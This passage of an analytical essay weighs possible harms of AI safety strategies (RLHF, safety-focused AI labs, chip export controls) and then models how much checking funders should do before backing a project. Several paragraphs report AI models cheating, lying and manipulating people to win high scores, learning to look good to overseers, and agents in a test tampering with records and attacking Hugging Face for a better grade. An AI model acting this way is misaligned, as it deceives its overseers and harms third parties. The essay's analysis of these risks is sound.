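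The main charge against RLHF is that it made AI more useful, and so more profitable, which sped up progress toward dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, replying to Christiano, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a chat assistant that anyone could use, released when people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training it on examples of good dialogue instead.

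Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about ChatGPT once they compared numbers. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that OpenAI could have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka still thought that the $10 billion did more damage than most AI spending, and that there was a small chance of a much larger effect on the race.

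Losing even a week could matter if it came at the wrong time. Christiano thought losing a week in 2018 mattered little, because few people were then working to reduce the risks. That is right if safety work depends mainly on which AI models exist to study. But if it depends on how many years people have had to train researchers and pass laws, the week is in effect lost at the end, when far more people are working on the problem.

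People did discuss this harm before it was obvious. Habryka recalls arguing for about two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and recalls Christiano replying that if this were true, more commercially minded researchers would already be working on it. But those conversations came after OpenAI had built the method, and nothing in Christiano's account shows that anyone in 2017 estimated its effect on AI progress. The harm therefore counts as examined late and judged small.

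Christiano also argued that other people became steadily more likely to develop RLHF without him. This reduces the harm he could have done, but it also reduces the benefit, because those people would have discovered how RLHF fails too.

Another charge is that RLHF covers up problems. It trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to its raters, which leaves behavior that looks fine but isn't. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. He added that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

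Such examples are now common. Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, gave a series of lectures in Toronto that November. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises his argument that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents tampered with records and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to get a good grade.

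Christiano now sees a "high risk" that AI systems will take over within three years. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the same period at 15%, and Infobae notes that he called the estimate a personal judgment.

The lectures are about training for high scores in general, and human ratings are only one source of scores, so the lectures aren't an admission that RLHF was a mistake. The failure they describe is also close to the one he expected in 2015, when he wrote that people would struggle to evaluate what models do. He seems to have underestimated how soon it would become dangerous. In 2023 he thought that almost all the arguments for disaster applied only beyond human-level AI, and that nobody knew how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether models would learn to deceive people despite simple countermeasures.

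The introduction to the lectures says RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) says it enabled the rollout of modern chatbots. Both claims are closer to Habryka's view than to Christiano's, though a speaker's biography is weak evidence about what would have happened without RLHF.

### Solving the problems people can see

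Critics who say RLHF covers up problems assume that it leaves them unsolved. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that safety work can do harm even when it solves a problem. Some problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and governments can understand them and are unlikely to release a system until those problems are solved. Others are too obscure or too hard to understand to hold up a release. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others.

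An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as its visible problems are solved, which will take four years, or two with a funder's help. There is also a hidden problem, which researchers have a 20% chance of solving each year. The chance that it is still unsolved at release is 41% without the funder's help and 64% with it. If the company will instead release the system after two years whatever happens, that chance is 64% either way, and the funder's help is a pure gain because it gets the visible problems solved before release.

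The argument therefore depends on whether leaders would wait. One commenter doubted they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had its "MechaHitler" episode. Another distrusted any argument against doing something good because others will respond badly. They worried more that work on visible problems makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A further objection is that the visible problems may be the important ones, in which case following the argument would move scarce researchers to work that doesn't matter.

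Events in 2026 support something in between. After the attack on Hugging Face made one kind of failure visible, the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress. But Amodei, who made the original proposal and now runs Anthropic, said he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models.

Wei Dai adds that problems obscure to leaders are usually obscure to researchers and funders too, so few people work on them. A funder who ranks proposals by measurable progress would therefore tend to favor work on visible problems. If leaders wait for those problems to be solved before releasing, the most successful projects would also bring releases forward the most, a form of shared leverage. Wei Dai prefers making hidden problems visible, which does not bring releases forward.

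Wei Dai suspected that someone had already made this argument, perhaps in the debate about RLHF, and asked readers for references. Wei Dai also found it "crazy" that such a simple argument was still available to write about in 2025. Of the harms in these three cases, this one is the most likely to have gone unexamined when people chose the strategy.

### Companies founded by people worried about AI

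People worried about AI helped to start DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, calls this the most infamous case of AI safety work speeding up AI, but notes that the contribution varied between the three.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky helped to run, also gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was controversial, and the interviewer in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *History's most important century* asked Karnofsky whether he regretted it. In the same interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to try and letting nine fail embarrassingly in case the tenth is a huge success. This is a good rule when a failure costs only the money, but a funder who fails to make an AI company safer may still have made it stronger.

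Anthropic's founders thought that staying out of AI would be worse than building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast is reckless. The company planned to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice.

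Critics answer that one more competitor makes everybody hurry. Bostrom's 2014 nanotechnology example includes both sides of this argument, since it is better if responsible people develop the technology first, but funding them leaves less time to prepare. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have known the objection. Amodei says that he and his co-founders have weighed the risks against the benefits since Anthropic began, and that he had earlier asked himself whether to work in the field at all. This harm therefore counts as one that Anthropic's founders, at least, examined and judged smaller than the benefits. DeepMind was founded before Bostrom published his example, so the example can't show what DeepMind's founders considered.

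In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky defends working at Anthropic. He thinks many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so the race isn't one that everyone would like to slow but nobody dares to slow first. If Anthropic withdrew, in his view, these developers would welcome the better odds of winning. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly. He would like slower progress, but thinks getting it this way would do more harm than good.

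Staying in the race gives a company three ways to reduce risk, according to Karnofsky:

- It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy.
- It can attract good staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to improve.
- It can study powerful models directly and tell the world what it finds.

This defence is about whether to leave now. Someone deciding whether to found OpenAI in 2015 faced far fewer competitors, and some of the companies that would fill a gap today, including Google and Microsoft on Habryka's account, are racing because of what OpenAI did. Karnofsky could therefore be right about Anthropic in 2025 even if the earlier foundings were mistakes. Each new company also makes the next one easier to justify, because it adds a competitor that will race regardless.

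The best recent evidence of influence is the response to Amodei's September 2026 essay. He called for companies to improve AI more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also supported the proposal. Altman probably would not have responded this way to a critic with no AI company.

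There is also evidence for the charge of racing. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, including at Anthropic. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that, while warning about the pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion. Governments were less receptive to a slowdown than competitors were. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins."

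Informing the world has also had mixed results. Christiano said in his lectures that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data on how fast AI research is speeding up. Infobae reports that they reached a conclusion similar to Christiano's but couldn't publish the results. The access Anthropic gives outside evaluators may change this, if they are free to report what they find.

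None of this shows how the industry would have developed without these companies, so critics and defenders can accept the same facts about 2026 and still disagree. The companies may have started the race they are now trying to slow. Or other people might have started it anyway, in which case the companies have brought the warnings attention they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Amodei explained that Anthropic hadn't slowed down earlier because he thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Christiano's view that a week in 2018 was a small loss is similar. The weakness in both views is that laws, treaties and evaluation methods also take years to develop, and people could have used a pause to work on those.

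### Export controls on chips

Amodei's plan depends partly on the remaining strategy, export controls. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters wanted to limit the computing power China could use to develop AI.

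The most common objection is that the controls push China into making its own chips. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has called a shift to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huang isn't a neutral witness, because Nvidia loses sales to Huawei, but those losses are real. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips in China in one quarter of 2025, and reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions.

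Huawei has certainly grown. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, expects 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had the power of about 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. (The H100 is a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit.)

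The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in its own data centre. Each has roughly half the power of an H100, so together they would roughly equal everything now at Horinger. But TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek currently intends to use the chips to run its models, not to train them.

Huawei is still far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate from November 2026 that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in production is even wider, as the table shows.

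| 2026 estimates by Epoch AI | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. This is partly because the controls stop Huawei's manufacturing partner from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had to use only Chinese memory, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, which means Huawei could grow quickly and still fall further behind.

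Defenders add that lifting the controls would help China much sooner than keeping them would. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks overstated, because on Epoch's figures a hundredfold increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's current output.

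These figures are about chips, but the controls were meant to slow down Chinese AI, and they have been less successful at that. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet finds that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which reports the research, attributes this partly to Chinese developers training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Chinese developers also rent foreign chips through cloud services. Smuggling is another gap in the controls, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

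People must already have worried in 2022 that controls would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, since any embargo gives its target a reason to make its own supplies. China had made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal years earlier, so the controls can't be responsible for all of Huawei's growth. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes the controls as both a brake and a spur. So far the brake has been stronger, and the people who judged this harm small seem to have been right. But the harm would be largest if China's chip industry no longer needed foreign technology at all, and that could only happen after 2030, where Epoch's comparison ends.

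A less obvious harm is political. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. The United States can widen its lead by tightening export controls or by speeding up its own AI. If no lead is ever large enough, export controls meant to make a slowdown possible become a reason to keep putting it off. But Qian mainly blames anxiety about China, and people with that anxiety would probably want to race even without export controls.

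The controls may also have made China less willing to cooperate. Amodei's plan ends with a global agreement, but Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. After four years of export controls, that suspicion is understandable. In 2022 people could have predicted that the controls would damage relations with China, but they could hardly have known that the leading American companies would be asking for a joint slowdown in 2026, which makes the damage more serious. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a harm whose size could be foreseen only later.

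### Unseen or underweighted

The table sorts the main harms. The second column gives the earliest sign of each in the sources discussed here, so the true date may be earlier.

| Alleged harm | Early sign of it | How to sort it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF: models learn to look good to their overseers | Christiano, 2015 | Examined and accepted as a first step |
| RLHF: faster AI progress | Habryka's arguments, about 2021 | Examined late and judged small |
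| RLHF: earlier release with hidden problems | Wei Dai, 2025 | Possibly never examined |
| Companies: racing | Bostrom, 2014 | Examined and judged smaller than the benefits, at least at Anthropic |
| Chip controls: a stronger Chinese chip industry | A familiar effect of embargoes | Probably examined and judged small |
| Chip controls: a joint slowdown becomes harder | Responses to Amodei, 2026 | Size foreseeable only later |

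Only one of the six harms may never have been examined, and two people who collect such harms have a similar impression of the whole field. Schmied's list goes well beyond these three strategies. For example, activists might turn people against their cause, a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and attempts to control AI systems might make them hostile. In a reply to a reader, Schmied wrote that people had already known about every item, in principle, several years earlier. DiGiovanni, who gathered recent warnings by Karnofsky, Wei Dai and others in *Quotes* (DiGiovanni), also thinks people already knew about nearly all of these effects.

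A list of known harms can't include any that nobody has thought of. Schmied thinks it unlikely that people know of every possible harm, and DiGiovanni asks whether anyone is allowing for those still undiscovered. But the lists can help us judge how often people discover new kinds of harm. If this happened regularly in AI safety work, a list from 2026 should contain several recent discoveries. In the Japanese drug records, by comparison, most of the risks identified after approval were new entries. Either AI safety work produces fewer unexpected harms than medicine or, more plausibly, nobody is watching it closely enough to notice them.

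"Known in principle" is also a low standard. Somebody may have described a harm in a blog post that the people choosing a strategy never read, or nobody may have worked out how large the harm would be for that strategy. When Christiano began work on RLHF, everyone involved could have known the general idea that safety research might speed up AI, and the effect would still have counted as zero in the estimate. In the model of unexamined harms, a harm counts as examined only if someone has investigated how the particular option would cause it.

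With that qualification, the cases suggest that many of the harms that get past evaluators are noticed but given too little weight. This can distort a ranking almost as much as missing the harm entirely. Suppose a project does 100 points of good and has a 30% chance of also doing 200 points of damage, so it is worth 40 points on average. An evaluator who never thinks of the damage scores it 100. One who thinks of it but puts the chance at 5% scores it 90. A reviewer who only checks for missing harms won't catch the second evaluator's error, because that evaluation already includes the damage.

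Overlooking a harm and misjudging its weight need different remedies. Looking for more pathways can reveal unseen harms, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate for a harm already on the list. Evaluators can also give a harm too much weight. For example, Schmied mentions the fear that caution would cause safety-minded developers to fall behind, which looks wrong now that Anthropic has taken the lead. If evaluators overweight harms as often as they underweight them, underweighting is ordinary noise, and shrinkage corrects for it.

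Shrinkage fails if the errors mostly favour the project, which is likely when the people judging a harm have a stake in the answer. Christiano assessed his own research. Amodei and Karnofsky defend a company in which they have large financial interests. They may all be right, and their arguments deserve an answer on the merits, but a funder shouldn't treat their estimates as unbiased. The judgment about Chinese chips is easier to trust because Epoch AI doesn't make or sell chips, and anyone can compare its estimates with later production.

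Other weights are much harder to check. DiGiovanni's *Quotes* includes a discussion of whether having only a few AI companies would be safer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains that a few companies could coordinate more easily and would be easier to regulate, but that small groups with great power have usually been bad for everyone else. Everybody in the debate knows about both effects. Rob Wiblin adds that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Someone who puts it at 50% may accept a dangerous concentration of power to avoid something worse, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will think this creates far more risk than it removes.

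DiGiovanni thinks any overall verdict on such effects would be arbitrary. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60%, but warns that this figure could easily change. Neither would learn much from a longer list of harms. For measurable harms, though, a funder can at least ask for an estimate before paying. Critics can dispute and improve a number like Christiano's figure of a few days for RLHF, but he published it more than five years after the work began.

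## How much scrutiny the leading option should get

Asking for an estimate like Christiano's takes time, and a funder who investigated every worry would never fund anything. One way to decide how far to go is to weigh the value of what a check might reveal against the staff time and delay it requires. A check is useful for this decision only if its result could change which project the funder backs.

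### What a check is worth

In an example with invented numbers, the leading project is worth 10 if it is harmless. A hidden harm would reduce its value by 20, bringing it to −10. The runner-up is worth 6 on average, after allowing for its own harms. Evaluators have found nothing wrong with the leader, and the remaining chance of harm is 0.146, the unrounded figure from the model of unexamined harms.

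With no further checks, the leader's expected value is 10 − 0.146 × 20, or about 7.1, so the funder should prefer it to the runner-up, which is worth 6. A perfect check would usually leave that choice unchanged. But 14.6% of the time it would reveal a harm, and the funder would gain 16 by switching to the runner-up, getting 6 instead of −10.

value of a perfect check = 0.146 × 16 = 2.3

The funder should therefore be willing to pay up to 2.3 for the check, about a third of what the leader is worth. A check that detects only half of harms is worth half as much. False alarms do less damage than missed harms, because they only make the funder switch from a project worth 10 to one worth 6. A check that detects every harm but also flags 10% of harmless projects is worth 2.0.

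More suspicion doesn't always justify a more expensive check. A perfect check is worth the most, 3.2 points, when the chance of harm is 20%, which is where the leader and the runner-up are equally good. Above 20%, the funder would choose the runner-up without a check, so checking helps only if it clears the leader. With a 60% chance of harm, that would happen 40% of the time and gain 4 points each time, so the check is worth only 1.6 points.

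*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same comparison to releasing an AI model after red-team tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. In the funder's example, the loss is 16 from backing a harmful leader and 4 from dropping a harmless one, so L is 4. Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%, which matches the funder's threshold.

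The amount of testing required depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and initially gives the model a 50% chance of being unsafe. The developer then needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm occurs at a rate of one in 100, but 92,097 if the rate is one in 10,000. Under existing practice, developers can easily run 915 tests but not 92,097.

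### When to stop looking

A search for harms usually takes weeks and may never be complete. Suppose evaluators find an existing harm at a rate of 0.2 per week, which gives an 18% chance of finding it in the first week and a 63% chance within five weeks. Each week's staff time and delay count as a loss of 0.1.

At the start, searching gains about 0.2 × 0.146 × 16, or 0.47 per week, which is well above the cost. But every week without a find makes a harm less likely, so the next week of searching is worth less. The evaluators should stop when the expected gain has fallen to the cost:

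0.2 × chance of harm × 16 = 0.1

chance of harm = 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 16) = 0.031

The odds of harm start at 0.171 and fall by 18% each week that the evaluators find nothing, so they reach this level after a little over eight weeks. If a harm exists, the evaluators have an 81% chance of finding it in that time. The search subtracts about 0.8 from the result on average, but even with that included, it raises the expected result from 7.1 to 8.2.

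The search ends at 3%, a much stricter threshold than the 20% at which the leader stops being the better choice. A funder at 14.6% can therefore be right both to prefer the leader and to delay paying for it.

*AdaStop* (2026) gives a rule of the same form for testing neural networks. Testers stop when the estimated chance of finding another fault falls below the cost of a test divided by the value of finding a fault. Because that estimate fluctuates, a cautious tester can run a fixed number of further tests after it first falls below the threshold. A risk-averse tester can wait until the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is below the threshold.

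The table changes one feature of the funder's example at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of harm at which to stop | Weeks without a find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 8.4 |
| All project values and harms ten times as large | 0.3% | 20.0 |
| Harm costs 50 instead of 20 | 1.1% | 13.7 |
| Only alternative is to keep the money, worth 0 | 5.0% | 5.9 |
| Each week costs 0.3 | 9.4% | 2.5 |
| Each week costs 0.5 | No search | 0 |
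| Funder can stop a harmful project at a total of 0 | 8.3% | 3.2 |

Larger stakes justify a longer search, but not proportionally longer. Multiplying every value by ten adds less than 12 weeks, because the chance of harm keeps falling as the search continues. The loss from delay has a more abrupt effect. When it exceeds about 0.47 a week, it outweighs the benefit of even the first week of searching.

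If the harm would reduce the leader's value by 50, the unchecked leader is worth only 2.7, and the funder would choose the runner-up without a search. The search is still worthwhile because it will probably show that the leader doesn't cause the harm.

Finding a harm in the leading option is more valuable when the runner-up is better, but only up to a point. If the runner-up is worth 8, the evaluators should search for about nine weeks. If it is worth 9, the funder should choose it immediately, because the leader could beat it by only one point and a full search would use up most of that advantage.

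Reversible choices need less checking in advance. In the last row of the table, the funder would notice the harm after paying and could stop the project before it did any net damage. If the funder could also switch to the runner-up in time to end with 4 points, searching in advance would gain only 2 points for each harm found and wouldn't be worth starting. But this only works if the harm becomes visible in time, and in medicine harms have often taken years to appear.

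The calculation also assumes that the search could eventually find any harm. Suppose instead that half of the 14.6% comes from harms this kind of search can't detect. The evaluators should then stop after about four and a half weeks, although an 11% chance of harm remains. Any further effort should go into a different kind of check.

Evaluators who check their results every week and stop when the results seem good enough may also stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to limit this risk when testing AI systems. After each test, the method updates an upper bound on the total probability of failures not yet seen, and testing stops when the bound falls below a chosen limit. The bound remains valid even though the results determine when testing stops. Testing will almost certainly stop eventually, provided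 the possible outcomes could in principle be numbered one by one. Otherwise, new outcomes could keep appearing forever. The tester still has to choose the limit, and a comparison of costs like the funder's can help.

### Which option to check first

So far the evaluators have searched only the leader. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the order in which to investigate several options when only one will be used. In his example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and is considering two technologies:

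- Alpha would save 100 or 55, with equal probability, and costs 15 to research.
- Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. It costs 20 to research.

The company should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper to research, better on average and less risky. Weitzman gives each option a "reservation price", the fallback value at which researching the option would just break even. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, calculate these prices for a version of the example that leaves out research time and interest. Alpha's price is 70, because its research cost of 15 equals the expected gain from a 50% chance of getting 30 more than a fallback of 70. Omega's price is 140, because its research cost of 20 equals the expected gain from a 20% chance of getting 100 more than a fallback of 140.

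Weitzman's rule is to investigate the option with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for alpha. The company can stop if omega succeeds, but it would still have reason to try omega after a good result for alpha.

Only outcomes above an option's reservation price affect this order, so omega would still come first if its failures were disastrous. The order can ignore bad outcomes because Weitzman assumes that the company must research a technology before using it, and so can never adopt a harmful one by accident.

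Funders can and do pay for projects they haven't checked. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies this case. Bad outcomes then matter a great deal. If a funder would otherwise take an option unchecked, the value of checking it is the expected loss avoided by switching to the fallback. For the leading option in the funder's example, this is again 0.146 × 16.

A funder should therefore look for bad news about the leading project and good news about the others, because nothing else can change its choice. Suppose that the runner-up's average value of 6 includes a 10% chance that it is really worth 16. A perfect search for that hidden benefit is worth about 0.9, because it has a 10% chance of raising the result from 7.1 to 16. A search for extra benefits in the leading project is worth nothing, because the funder already plans to pay for it.

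The option most worth checking may not be the favourite. In the earlier comparison of a speculative option and a well-studied one, shrinkage reversed the ranking, giving the speculative option a posterior mean of 0.4 and the well-studied one 1.6. Learning the true value of the well-studied option would hardly ever change the choice, so it is worth about 0.0005. Learning the true value of the speculative option is worth about 0.047, over 90 times as much, because that option might turn out to be excellent. A speculative project with a very high score can therefore be worth investigating even if it would be a bad one to fund.

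Doval gives an example in which the second-best option should be investigated first, even though both are worth investigating. A student can attend school A, which is worth 2.5 on average and at least 1, or school B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. Visiting either school costs 0.25. Under Weitzman's rule, the student visits A first. But a student who can enrol without visiting should start with B. If B is bad, the student can accept A unseen and save the cost of a second visit. If B is good, the student visits A before choosing.

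Beyhaghi and Cai report that when checks are optional, finding the best plan for a long list of options is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always solves the problem exactly. A simpler approach is to decide in advance which options to take only after a check, and the best plan of this kind achieves at least 80% of the highest possible value. Under the best plan overall, there is at most one particular option that the searcher might accept without a check. *The Gittins Index* (2025) adds that all the approximate methods it lists for this problem use a more general form of Weitzman's rule as a component.

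Weitzman warned that the rule can fail if there is time for only some of the investigations. For example, a company that could research only one technology should choose alpha. The rule can also fail if the options are related, because investigating one then provides information about the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that such an option should be investigated earlier, but saw no simple rule for how much earlier. This gives a funder a reason to check for harms that several leading projects might share, such as the risk that publishing their results would speed up AI development.

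A special case of the rule applies when a single project has several possible harmful pathways and confirming any one of them would disqualify it. Evaluators should start with the pathway that has the highest chance of being real per unit of effort spent checking it. For example, a pathway with a 6% chance of being real that takes a week to check comes before one with a 9% chance that takes three weeks.

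### Dividing a budget across the list

Weitzman's rule assumes that each investigation reveals an option's full value. If each investigation gives only another noisy measurement, the problem becomes how many measurements to give each option. Engineers face this problem when they compare designs in a simulator whose results vary from run to run. A standard answer is optimal computing budget allocation, from *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization* (Chen, Lin and Yücesan, 2000).

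Under this rule, a rival gets more measurements if it is noisy or close to the leader. When all the options are equally noisy, a rival's share is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the leader. The leader's share is then the square root of the sum of the squares of the rivals' shares. With nine equally close rivals, the leader gets √9 = 3 times as many measurements as each rival, or 3 out of every 12, which is a quarter of the total.

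The leading option gets more scrutiny than each rival because its measurements count in all nine comparisons, while each rival's count in only one. But it shouldn't get nine times as much, because the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1 ÷ (number of leader's measurements) + 1 ÷ (number of rival's measurements). A very precise figure for the leader is therefore little help if the rival's figure is imprecise.

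"Top-two" methods commonly give the leading option half of all measurements. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proposes picking the option that currently seems best and the one most likely to beat it, then flipping a coin to decide which to measure next. With a fair coin, the leader gets half of the measurements in the long run, and the method automatically divides the rest well among the rivals. Russo proves that, as evidence accumulates, using a fair coin is never worse than the best possible allocation by more than a factor of two.

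*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm* (Jourdan and Degenne, 2022) gives limits for the leader's ideal share of scrutiny when errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every option. The share is never more than a half and, for K options, never less than 1 ÷ (1 + √(K − 1)). For ten options, the lower limit is 25%, which is the ideal share when all nine rivals are equally close to the leader. The ideal share approaches a half when one rival is close and the others are far behind.

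The next table shows how much measurement each division requires under their formula when the nine rivals are equally close and the funder wants high confidence.

| Leader's share | Each rival's share | Measurements needed, compared with the best division |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.25 times |
| 25% | 8.3% | 1 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.7 times |

In this case, giving the leader half the measurements is no better than giving every option the same number. It does much better when most rivals are clearly worse. In one of Russo's experiments, five designs had success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The top-two methods needed fewer than half as many measurements as equal shares to reach the same confidence. Jourdan and Degenne recommend half for someone who knows nothing about the options in advance, though they found that adjusting the share along the way was much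 faster on hard problems.

Giving the leader almost all of the measurements is a much bigger mistake than choosing wrongly between a quarter and a half. Russo also tested Thompson sampling, an older method that measures each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. Once the leader seems 95% likely to be the best, the method measures other options only about once in 20 times. It needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

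*Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (Nguyen and Dam, 2026) studies a top-two method that favours rivals with fewer measurements when the evidence against them is similar. It also analyses a safeguard that measures the least-measured option whenever its count falls below √(t ÷ K), where t is the number of measurements so far and K is the number of options. With ten options and 1,000 measurements, each option would get at least about ten. The paper keeps the leader's share of measurements fixed, and notes that this can increase the total number needed.

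These results are only a rough guide to searching for hidden harms. They assume that measurements are unbiased and that errors average out, which isn't true of an unexamined harm. They also concern how to identify the best option, even when the top two are so similar that choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. Still, they are good evidence against spending the whole budget on checking the leading option.

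### What better estimates are worth

The size of the total budget is a separate question. The simulation of thirty interventions described earlier used an error spread of 50 lives saved per million dollars. With a spread of 200, the top-ranked intervention really saved a median of 85 lives per million dollars. Reducing the spread to 50 raised this to 181. By the bell-curve formulas, the top-ranked intervention also has about a 16% chance of being harmful when the spread is 200, compared with 0.1% when it is 50.

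A funder with $100 million to give away would save 9,600 more lives by using the more accurate ranking. With that ranking, $47 million would save as many lives as $100 million would with the poor estimates, so the funder could spend as much as $53 million on evaluation, or about $1.8 million per intervention, without saving fewer lives.

That is a maximum, and real evaluations would rarely justify so much. If the errors are random noise, cutting them by a factor of four takes 16 times as much data. The early improvements also help most. By the same formulas, quadrupling the data cuts the error spread from 200 to 100 and raises the winner's average true value from about 91 to 144. Cutting the spread from 100 to 50 takes another 12 times the original data and adds only 38. The simulation also assumes that the winning intervention can absorb all the money without becoming less effective, and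 that options differ as much as the chosen spread implies.

### Objections to extra scrutiny

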